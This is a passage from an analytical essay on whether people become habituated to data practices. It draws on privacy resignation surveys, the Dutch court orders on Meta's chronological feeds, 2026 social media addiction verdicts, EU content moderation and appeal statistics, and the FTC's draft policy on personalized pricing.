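Companies that collect personal data often explain this kind of contradiction as a trade in which people reluctantly give up data in return for a service. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested this explanation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a survey of 1,506 Americans. They found that 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and that 65% had come to accept that they had little control. They classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

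The definition separates what people want from what they expect to get. Someone who consents to a trade should be able to say that it is fair, but 91% of respondents rejected the idea that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge. The 58% figure measures how many people held the two views together and is not evidence that one led to the other. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 55% of people would still have agreed with both, because both were popular.

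When Turow, Hennessy and Draper described a realistic situation to respondents, those who knew more about marketers' methods were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for their data. Their choice could reflect either informed acceptance or resignation. Turow and colleagues interpret it as resignation, since people who know how much companies already collect may see little point in refusing a discount.

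*The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) goes further, arguing that resignation is a reasonable response to a situation people cannot change, and that companies encourage it with confusing policies, soothing labels and settings that are tiresome to use. Unlike the ordinary idea of habituation, this account includes a motive for the company, because a customer who objects but has given up doesn't complain or change any settings. Proving that a company intends this is much harder than proving that its settings are tiresome, since a badly designed menu will discourage people whatever its designers intended.

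This research is about data collection for marketing. Feed ranking uses much the same data, but a person may be resigned to the collection and still enjoy the resulting feed. A survey about ranking would therefore have to ask about the feed itself, and giving users a working control over the feed would be a better test.

### Choosing a feed under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one version that does not rely on profiling. Platforms may still make the profiled version the default.

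Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people choose the unprofiled feed. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was still looking for this figure two years after the obligation took effect. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that in August 2025 the Commission was inviting bids for research into how often people use these controls, including the switch to that feed.

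Even a very low share of users choosing an unprofiled feed would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 20% of users would prefer that feed, that half of them know their feed is profiled, and that half of those who know can find the setting. Only 5% of all users would then switch. If the app also restored the profiled feed at every visit, and one in ten of those still switching gave up each time, about 35% of the original switchers would remain after ten visits, or less than 2% of all users. That is less than a tenth of the share who would prefer the unprofiled feed.

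The numbers are invented, but Facebook and Instagram users did face these obstacles. Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules* describes how Instagram put its chronological feed behind the Instagram logo, while Facebook put its in a separate menu. Users who found the option lost it when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this in September 2025, before the parliamentary election on 29 October. According to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), the group argued that public debate suffers when people cannot be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

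On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The judge did not accept that moving to another part of the app meant users had changed their minds, and wrote that making them choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue". This resembles what Draper and Turow describe, though the court was applying a legal rule and did not measure users' fatigue.

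Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, but it did not give Bits of Freedom everything it wanted. The court considered a small downward arrow a clear enough sign of a menu. It did not rule on the complaint that the unprofiled feed lacked important functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. Meta still denies breaking the law and intends to argue this in separate proceedings. According to Fabbri, Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

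The order has created something close to an experiment. Since January 2026, Dutch users have been able to find an unprofiled feed easily and keep it, while users in the rest of the EU still have the old design. Researchers with access to Meta's figures could compare how the share of users choosing that feed changed in the Netherlands and in another EU country, such as Belgium. Publicity about the case would inflate the Dutch figure somewhat. About 4% of users were due to keep the old interface until mid-March while Meta dealt with technical faults, and they would make a better comparison group if Meta had picked them at random.

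A sharp rise in use in the Netherlands would mean that the old design had kept people from choosing the option. If use stayed low, acceptance would become a more plausible explanation, but not the only one. Most people leave defaults alone, some still won't know that the option exists, and others may dislike profiling but dislike a chronological feed with fewer functions even more. Fabbri leaves open whether users will exercise the control to which the law now entitles them.

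### Verdicts and enforcement in 2026

By 2026, endless feeds and autoplaying videos had been ordinary for years. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing these features for Instagram and YouTube and had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July, Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

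A jury in New Mexico also found against Meta in March, in a case about children's mental health and sexual exploitation on its platforms, and set a penalty of $375 million. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the judge added $567 million in August and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Later that month, Meta settled with dozens of other states in the second week of a trial in Oakland. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* puts the settlement at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. The upper figure depends on TikTok and YouTube. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, roughly 30% of the money is due only if both companies adopt matching restrictions and make payments of their own.

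The settlement brings back the chronological feed as a safeguard. Meta says that teenagers will be able to make an unpersonalized feed their default, that it will periodically remind them of the option, and that parents can require it. The reminders and the parental setting remove two of the obstacles that made low use in Europe hard to interpret, but when a parent requires the feed, its use doesn't show what the teenager wanted.

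Other cases ended without a verdict. Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026) reports that in July a Florida teenager dropped a claim against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) describes a pretrial settlement in November. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so these cases are weaker evidence of changing judgment than the two verdicts.

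Jurors are ordinary people who have presumably used such feeds themselves, and familiarity did not stop them from finding fault. But they judged after hearing far more than a typical user does. The states that sued Meta relied heavily on its internal research, which they obtained through the courts. In this respect a trial resembles the focus groups on personalized pricing, where people objected once someone had explained the practice to them. Two juries are also a small sample, and they were deciding whether companies had broken the law, which is a narrower question than whether a feed is acceptable.

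The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in February, when it provisionally found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It faces a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission made a provisional finding against Meta in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In November, it said TikTok's For You feed risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok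 to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). TikTok rejected that finding too.

The legal basis is open to challenge. The Commission relies on the duty of large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, a duty that applies whether or not any user complains. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, objects that the law mentions addictive design only in its recitals, introductory passages with no formal legal force, so a platform could not know what standard it had to meet. The science is also unsettled. Some researchers compare the effect of social media to that of gambling, while others have found that young people who use it in moderation have higher well-being than those who do not use it at all.

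These cases are good evidence that a practice can stop seeming normal after years of daily use, but weaker evidence that people returned to an earlier standard. Facebook's users objected to exposure in 2006 and Twitter's objected to losing chronological order in 2016, whereas the complaint in 2026 was mainly about compulsive use by children. The American remedies also apply mostly to users under 18. An adult juror could want those limits for a teenager and still consider their own feed normal.

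## Platform records on automated moderation and appeals

Outsiders can rarely count the posts that a ranked feed leaves out. Removals are easier to study, because a platform that takes down a post in the European Union has to tell the person who wrote it and file a record with the Commission. These records cover billions of decisions, many of them made by software. But the companies are reporting on themselves, and the number of decisions and complaints is a poor measure of what people think.

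### From detection to an outside ruling

An automated decision starts with detection. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June of that year, describes three main tools. One limits how fast an account can post, to stop bots. Another matches new uploads against material Meta has already found to break its rules. The third uses AI to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. The software may then leave the post up, remove it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer.

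The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send affected users a statement of reasons for demotions as well as removals. The statement must mention any use of automation. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision entirely to software. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta decided half of all complaints within 0.9 hours.

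A user who loses an appeal can take the dispute to a certified outside body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven of these bodies, all currently free for users because the platform pays the fees whichever side wins. Their rulings do not bind the platform. The user can also sue, or complain to a national regulator, which looks for breaches of the law and does not normally decide whether a particular post should be restored.

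Every step after the first depends on the notice. If a user whose post was demoted never gets it or overlooks it, the process usually ends there.

Some steps have also been hard to use. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found fault with the reporting and complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram, and on 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promised changes legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has four months to put its form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from 11 to 20. If reports jump in spring 2027, the old form probably accounted for much of the earlier lack of reports.

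### What the EU's records count

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the statements of reasons that platforms submit for their moderation decisions. Its front page shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over a rolling 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Unsafe products and missing consumer information are among the most common violations, which means that much of the total concerns shop listings rather than posts.

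The 43% depends on how each company fills in the form. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but did not mark the corresponding database entries that way. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements that eight large social platforms filed for the second half of 2025. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the whole period was 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. Because of such gaps and delays, a sudden rise in removals could have appeared in the database weeks late.

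The statements contain no personal data, and outsiders cannot link them to particular users or posts. Researchers therefore cannot follow one person through several restrictions to see whether they stop appealing. They also cannot tell how well users understood the explanations they received. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 real statements, one per platform, using the database entries, not the messages sent to users.

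The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, when they reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer Shein, so the average is a poor guide to any one platform. Neither number of appeals can be divided by the 3.8 billion statements to get an appeal rate, because the periods and platforms differ.

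### One platform over six months

Instagram's report for the first half of 2025 allows a cleaner calculation. Meta removed 14,311,501 pieces of ordinary content, meaning content other than advertising and shop listings, from Instagram in the EU. Software made 12,325,509 of these removals, or 86.1%. Meta received 1,494,708 complaints about removals of this kind and restored 559,393 pieces of content:

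- Appeal rate: 1,494,708 ÷ 14,311,501 = 10.4%
- Reversal rate among appeals: 559,393 ÷ 1,494,708 = 37.4%
- Share of all removals reversed on appeal: 559,393 ÷ 14,311,501 = 3.9%

All three figures cover the same platform, region and type of content, but they don't cover exactly the same set of removals. Some complaints concern removals from before January, and some restorations follow complaints from an earlier period. Meta also combines complaints about decisions by software with those about decisions by people, so 10.4% is not the appeal rate for automated removals alone.

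Users did not appeal about 12.8 million of the removals. If 37.4% of those were also wrong, Meta left another 4.8 million mistakes uncorrected. That rate may not apply, though, because people who appeal are more likely to think they did nothing wrong, and a spammer with thousands of deleted comments has little reason to contest each one.

Meta's own quality checks suggest a much lower rate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 87% of removals on Instagram worldwide were correct, so up to 13% were mistakes. If 13% of the EU removals were mistakes, that would be about 1.86 million, of which appeals corrected 0.56 million, or three in ten. If Meta was also right every time it rejected an appeal, the other 1.3 million mistakes would all be among the removals nobody appealed, making up about 10% of them. The reversal rate for appealed removals was nearly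 four times that. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines different periods and regions.

TikTok's figures show a similar contrast. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, while in Maynard's data TikTok reversed 46.2% of complaints in the same period. Both figures can be accurate if people complain mainly about mistakes, although the complaints may also cover decisions that TikTok didn't count when calculating the 97.6%.

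Instagram's appeal rate also varied widely with the reason for removal:

| Reason for removal | Content removed | Removed by software | Complaints as a share of removals | Restored as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 6,829,293 | 99.6% | 4.2% | 22.4% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 91.9% | 21.4% | 59.2% |
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 88.8% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Bullying and harassment | 851,416 | 59.5% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
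| Intellectual property | 542,064 | 68.1% | 8.2% | 77.9% |

Users seldom contested intellectual property removals, but they usually won when they did, though some may have won because the rights holder withdrew the claim. They contested removals for hateful conduct almost twice as often and usually lost. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't indicate that the decisions are sound. The overall rate also depends on the mix of violations, so a wave of spam could lower it even if users' attitudes didn't change. Spam made up nearly half of all removals, and without it the appeal rate would have been 16.1%.

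### Demotions that almost nobody contests

Instagram also demoted about 3.1 million pieces of content in the EU during those six months, nearly all automatically. It received 5,638 complaints about demotions, a rate of 0.2%. People may care less about losing some of their audience than about losing a post, though one category suggests that visibility matters to them too.

Instagram can label a post that fact-checkers rate as false, which gives the author a way to find out about the rating. Meta demoted 68,366 pieces of content for this reason and received 4,871 complaints, about one for every 14 demotions. It made roughly three million demotions in all other categories combined and received 767 complaints, about one for every 3,900. Meta lifted 8% of the contested fact-checking demotions and half of the contested demotions in the other categories.

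The comparison is uncontrolled. People whose posts fact-checkers have called false may be unusually keen to argue, and some demotions affect only the feed of the user who reported the content, so its author would have little to complain about. The 767 complainants are far too few and too unusual to show how many other demotions were wrong. Still, their success rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stayed quiet because Meta made no mistakes.

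### Appeal rates over time

To detect habituation, researchers would need records showing that appeal rates fell as automation spread, while the types of violation and the accuracy of decisions stayed much the same. No public data series comes close to showing this. The Commission's common reporting format took effect only in July 2025, and TikTok was already removing 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of that year. Social Media Today reports 94.1% for the first half of 2026. If users did become accustomed to automated removal, much of that change could have happened before comparable records began.

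Appeal rates can mislead when read alone. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines Meta's worldwide actions against nudity and sexual content in late 2024. These actions roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million, while the number of appeals stayed level, so the appeal rate fell by about half. But successful appeals more than doubled, and Davy infers that at least part of the surge consisted of wrongful removals. Someone watching only the appeal rate might have concluded instead that Meta was making better decisions or that users were getting used to them.

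Davy argues that platforms should publish precision, the share of removed content that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking content they caught. Estimating either requires people to check a sample of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. The Digital Services Act requires only "indicators of accuracy" for automated systems. Meta's indicator is the share of automated actions later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined and partly depends on who appeals. Meta has since published worldwide precision figures, but not for each type of violation.

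A platform could study habituation more directly with data it already has. It could compare people facing their first removal with people facing their fifth for the same kind of violation, and separate out those whose earlier appeals had failed. A fifth removal is more likely to be justified than a first, so the platform would also have to check a sample of the removals by hand.

### What restricted users think happened

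Surveys offer some evidence on how people interpret these decisions. Sarah Myers West's *Censored, suspended, shadowbanned* (2018) analysed reports from 519 social media users whose content or accounts had been restricted. Without a clear explanation, they formed their own theories and often suspected that other people had flagged them. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users, 37% of whom did not understand why their post was removed. Like the Facebook users who blamed their friends for missing posts, these users may not think to question the software.

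*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several appeal procedures in an online experiment and found that none made participants see the automated decision as fairer than having no appeal did. In their written appeals, participants challenged the use of automation as well as the particular decision. The experiment did not follow people through repeated restrictions, so it doesn't show whether a failed appeal makes someone less likely to try again.

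Users can also have practical reasons not to complain. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly make plainly unfounded complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. Many of those complaints may have been abusive, but a user who has heard of the rule might hesitate to complain when unsure of their case.

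Very few people take their complaints on to an outside body. Maynard found 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770, and platforms lost 85.5% of those. For Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, the Commission put the share that platforms lost at 52% of closed cases. The two figures cover different platforms, and a body can rule against a platform without anyone examining the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, so some of their losses may be closer to forfeits.

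Outside bodies can notice patterns that an individual user cannot. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the Appeals Centre found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases and criticised striking, recurring problems. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the bodies' fee structure, which was meant to reward quality, now rewards taking on as many cases as possible. They call for research before the flaw becomes fatal.

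### The mistaken bans of 2025

In mid-2025 many people complained that Meta had wrongly disabled their Instagram or Facebook accounts and had in some cases accused them of child sexual exploitation. Tens of thousands signed a petition. The BBC reported that Meta had told three people their accounts were permanently disabled, then restored the accounts soon after journalists raised their cases. More than 100 others then contacted the BBC with similar stories. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

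In the first half of 2025, Meta terminated 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU, 92% of them automatically. It received 11.9 million complaints about terminations and restored 4.6 million accounts, a number equal to 39% of complaints and 10.5% of terminations. Many of the terminated accounts were presumably fake, and some restorations may have followed a routine identity check. Meta published only half-year totals, which can't show whether mistakes increased in June.

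The wave of automated bans came to public notice when users compared their cases online and took them to journalists, whose questions also got some accounts restored. Formal appeals existed throughout but did not expose the pattern, because one rejected appeal looks like an isolated dispute and an accusation of child abuse gives people a strong reason to keep quiet. These users had evidently not come to see automated bans as normal, but the complaint system handled each of them separately.

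Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, agreed to examine how Meta disables accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes this as the Board's first review of the subject. The same page discloses that a bug more than doubled wrongful content removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but it does not give the number of people affected.

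### The case for automation

Platforms argue that human reviewers could never look at everything people post. Meta counts hundreds of billions of new pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Reviewing 200 billion pieces at ten seconds each would take more than a million people, each working 500 hours a quarter. Meta has about 40,000 people working on safety and security.

Software also finds harm that nobody has reported. Meta removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such cases, including over two million about shared photos and videos. A system that relied on user complaints would miss many of these cases, because a child in an abusive photograph usually cannot report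 it and a person who falls for a scam may not recognise it.

The argument for automation is stronger for detection than for final decisions. Checking each of Instagram's 12.3 million automated removals in the EU for one minute would take about 205,000 hours, or roughly 200 people working for six months. The estimate excludes accounts and advertisements, and difficult cases would take longer. There is good reason to let software act first, because a dangerous post could spread while it waits for a reviewer, but a person could still check the decision afterwards. The companies are moving toward less human review. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in its latest update, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and Meta expects newer AI models to need less human review while making fewer mistakes.

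Before fully launching a new moderation tool, Meta records what the tool would have done and has people check the results. After launch, it monitors how many users appeal and how often they succeed, and engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. But if users gradually gave up on appealing, a lower number of appeals could come to look normal, and this monitoring might miss a faulty tool.

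Meta also audits random samples of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. But a worldwide average from these audits can hide large local differences. In the first half of 2025, Meta restored 22.1% of the Danish-language content on Instagram that its software had acted on, compared with 6.1% of the Spanish. Danish speakers may appeal more often, or the software may be less accurate in Danish. Finding out would require separate audits in each language.

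## Legal and regulatory records: whether official standards move

Meta's engineers judge a moderation tool partly by whether its appeal numbers look normal. Common practice can also affect the standards courts and regulators use, even though those standards ought to have a firmer basis. A judge may apply a legal test that depends on what people expect. An agency may stop pursuing a practice that the law still forbids, and legislators may leave a statute unchanged while companies adopt methods its drafters never considered. The evidence about courts is much better because courts explain their decisions in public, while agencies seldom explain why they did not open a case.

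### Court rulings and public expectations

*Privacy Nicks* predicts that public habituation will weaken the law, because the *Katz* test depends partly on how much privacy people expect. Judges have worried about the related problem that, if people base their expectations on court rulings, a court that looks to those expectations will only be relying on its own earlier decisions.

Two American law professors tested this idea with surveys before and after *Riley*, the unanimous 2014 ruling that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Respondents imagined a person under arrest and said which of eight phone searches the police could carry out without a warrant. Two weeks before the ruling, 700 people thought on average that 66% of the searches required a warrant. A week after it, the average in a new sample of 751 people was 72%. The average was 66%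 again after one year and 65% after two.

The increase came entirely from the 40% of respondents in the second survey who said they had heard of the ruling. Their average was 77%, while the others stayed close to the earlier figure. Opinions about physical searches, such as opening packages in the person's car, did not change significantly at any point. *Riley* was front-page news and no justice dissented, so few rulings about police searches would be more likely to change what people expect.

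At the end of the later surveys, the professors told everyone about the ruling and repeated the questions. Among people who had not known about it, the average rose from 67% to 84%. The professors were cautious about this result because people tend to echo what they have just read in a survey.

A few other answers moved towards less privacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the belief that police would violate people's reasonable expectations by remotely switching on a laptop's webcam fell from 4.03 to 3.75 over the two years. For facial recognition at a public sporting event, it fell from 2.67 to 2.47. These declines are consistent with gradual habituation, but news coverage is at least as likely a cause. Answers about tracking cars and phones hardly changed, and most people would never notice the police using their webcam, so they had little opportunity to get used to it.

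In *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) compared opinions much further apart in time. They asked 118 American adults, recruited online, to rate the intrusiveness of various police methods from 0 to 100. Fifteen of the methods came from a 1993 survey by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher. Thirty years later, people generally found these methods at least as intrusive as before. The rating for looking through someone's bank records, which the Supreme Court has long allowed without a warrant, rose from 71.6 to 86.4.

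The only significant fall was for questioning a person on a public sidewalk for ten minutes, from 69.5 to 46.4. Jacobi and Jaeger offer two explanations that they cannot yet separate. People may have absorbed *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 ruling that let police briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, or they may have become used to such stops. Street stops are also among the most visible and publicised methods on the list. In the hotel surveys, too, acceptance seemed to grow for the surcharge that guests could see. But the fall was for only one method out of 15, and the online panel may differ from the people who answered in 1993.

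In the same session, the 118 participants considered eight cases in which police obtained information stored by a new technology. For each case, they read that 23%, 51%, 74% or 89% of people believed there was a reasonable expectation of privacy. Participants themselves expressed a stronger expectation of privacy when they read that a majority believed this than when they read that 23% did, but the size of the majority made no significant difference. This experiment has the same weakness as the reminder about *Riley*, because participants answered right after reading the figure.

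Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) conclude that other people's views strongly influence what someone considers a reasonable expectation, while precedent and government action have little influence. If that is right, a company or agency that wanted to lower expectations would do better to persuade people that most others don't mind than to win a court case.

Neither project tested what happens when people live with a practice for years. The professors who studied *Riley* followed opinion for only two years, and the ruling gave people more protection, so there was no new intrusion to get used to. Jacobi and Jaeger's experiment took place in a single session. Their comparison with 1993 covers enough time, but few respondents can have had the police read their diary or tail them in a patrol car. The *Riley* professors themselves noted that most of the public never sees most police searches and so cannot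 get used to them. People encounter ranked feeds and surge fares far more often, so their opinions of these practices may not be as stable as their opinions of police searches.

The argument in *Privacy Nicks* also depends on judges following the public's views, and Jacobi and Jaeger found no sign that they do. Across the 15 older methods, the public's ratings did not correlate significantly with the Supreme Court's rulings (r = −0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). With only 15 methods, though, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Jacobi and Jaeger suspect that judges mistake their own expectations for society's. If so, the law could still drift, because a judge who has got used to a practice may assume that everyone else has too.

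### Consumer expectations in the FTC's draft

American consumer law has a test much like the one in *Katz*. A company deceives its customers if it is likely to mislead someone acting reasonably, and what people can reasonably believe about a price depends partly on what sellers normally do. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applied this test to personalized pricing in a draft for public comment, the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*.

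In the FTC's view, shoppers expect the price on a shelf or a product page to be the same one everyone else sees at that moment. A shop that uses personal data to set individual prices should therefore tell customers so, and explain the basis for the prices and the types of data used. But this duty applies only "where consumers reasonably expect" that personal data will not affect the price. The FTC accepts that ride-hailing fares vary with supply and demand in each neighbourhood, and that insurance premiums and interest rates depend on the individual. It calls personalized pricing "a long-established norm in some markets".

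Common practice is therefore part of the rule. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made the same appeal to expectations when the agency announced the draft. The FTC does not cite a survey of what shoppers expect from a shelf price, but the claim is plausible, since few people in the 2026 focus groups had heard of personalized pricing.

A duty of this kind could weaken as companies comply with it. The FTC writes that an accurate and complete notice would probably "dispel any reasonable expectation" that the price is the same for everyone. If most supermarkets posted such notices for ten years, shoppers might come to expect individual prices everywhere, and a supermarket without a notice could then argue that it had misled nobody.

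The FTC could answer that argument by saying that the supermarket had misled customers about the reason for the price, for example by presenting a surcharge as a reward. It could also call the hidden surcharge unfair, which under the statute means that it causes a substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. People can suffer such an injury whatever they expect, so unfairness is the stronger claim if expectations shift. In the draft, however, the FTC ties the disclosure duty to expectations whether it calls the omission unfair or deceptive.

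It is also unclear how anyone would establish what consumers expect in a particular market. *Antitrust and Competition Update* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes the draft as vague about which industries the duty covers. Advertising groups told the FTC that the proposal would create "confusion and uncertainty", according to MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026). A borderline industry might exempt itself from the rule just by making personalized prices common.

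Disclosure might restrain companies more than this suggests. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, a law firm's commentary, compares the draft with state rules that require a single fixed sentence. New York, for example, makes companies tell customers that an algorithm set the price using their personal data. The FTC would also have shops explain their reasons, which InfoLawGroup expects them to struggle to do without alarming people. A grocer might well decide not to charge parents more for milk if it had to tell them it was doing so because they had several children.

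### Enforcement priorities

In 2024, two years before the draft, the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to demand information about the same practice from companies that supply pricing technology, according to Alston & Bird, another law firm. Staff published preliminary findings in January 2025. In the spring of 2026, Mondaq's legal commentary *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In On Dynamic And Algorithmic Pricing* still described the agency's approach as unclear.

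A change of leadership is a simpler explanation for the FTC's public record in 2025 than a new acceptance of personalized pricing. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency in 2024, called the practice surveillance pricing. Ferguson, her successor, dislikes that term, but as a commissioner he voted for the agency's study of the practice and warned at the time about how much companies could learn from personal data. The agency also had other cases to pursue, including several about hidden fees.

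The FTC returned to the subject in October 2026, citing "growing public concern", and ordered nine companies, among them Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Enforcement attention to this subject fell and rose again within about two years, which is too fast for habituation to be a likely cause. It also recovered while the practice was, if anything, spreading.

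To show that an agency had normalized a practice, a researcher would need to know why its staff closed inquiries or never opened them. Vaughan had records of that kind of reasoning at NASA. The FTC's votes and press releases are a poor substitute because they contain little about the cases the commission decided not to bring.

Even the new draft gives only limited assurance about the future, because the FTC wrote it as guidance that does not bind the agency or anyone else. Later commissioners could abandon the policy without asking Congress or showing that public opinion had changed. The FTC approved the proposal by two votes to none and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

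### Old statutes and new prices

The law behind the draft is much older than algorithmic pricing. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention personal data. Its general wording lets the FTC apply it to new methods. The FTC cites a 1937 Supreme Court decision to explain why a shop could mislead customers by describing a price only as "specially selected" for them. In that case, encyclopedia sellers had falsely told people they had been specially selected to receive free books.

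Prosecutors in California also sued without a new pricing statute. Smalley reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by several district attorneys, who accused it of showing customers lower prices in the parking lot than inside the store. The FTC's draft gives a similar example of a retailer that charges more on its website because it knows from data that the customer is already at the store.

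But the statute's age also leaves gaps. As the FTC acknowledges, Congress has never given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright. That power would have had little use when shops set one price for each product and knew nothing about most of their customers. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that consumers used to be "essentially anonymous when the price is set". That anonymity came from the limits of technology rather than from any law, so people lost much of its protection once companies could identify each customer, even though no official had changed a rule.

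Unless legislators pass a new law to restore the balance, the written standard will stay the same while customers become worse off. The Center for American Progress argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* that the FTC could partly restore the balance itself, by limiting harmful uses of personal data as well as requiring disclosure. The FTC takes no position on whether personalized pricing can be unfair even when the company fully discloses it.

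### Credit scores and the limits of prediction

American officials have spent decades deciding when companies may charge people according to what their data predict. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how lenders came to rely on credit scores, which rank people by how likely they are to repay. When Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, offered scoring to 50 lenders in the late 1950s, only one responded. Many credit managers thought they should judge a borrower's character in person.

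Government helped spread credit scoring. A 1974 law and its amendments banned lenders from using race, sex and other personal traits in credit decisions, and the Federal Reserve's rules for applying it distinguished "statistically sound" methods from all others. Lenders then had a reason to adopt scores, because a formula helped them answer accusations of discrimination. By the end of the 1970s, they used scoring in 20 to 30% of credit decisions. In 1995 the housing agency Freddie Mac began using FICO scores to classify home loans, which made scores standard in mortgage lending almost immediately.

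In this case, officials led the industry rather than slowly adjusting to its practices. They promoted credit scoring as a remedy for prejudice when many lenders were still unconvinced, and their approval made it ordinary. The result may have been better than the system it replaced, in which some lenders had given Black applicants fewer points because of their race. An official standard can therefore normalize a practice without anyone forgetting what came before.

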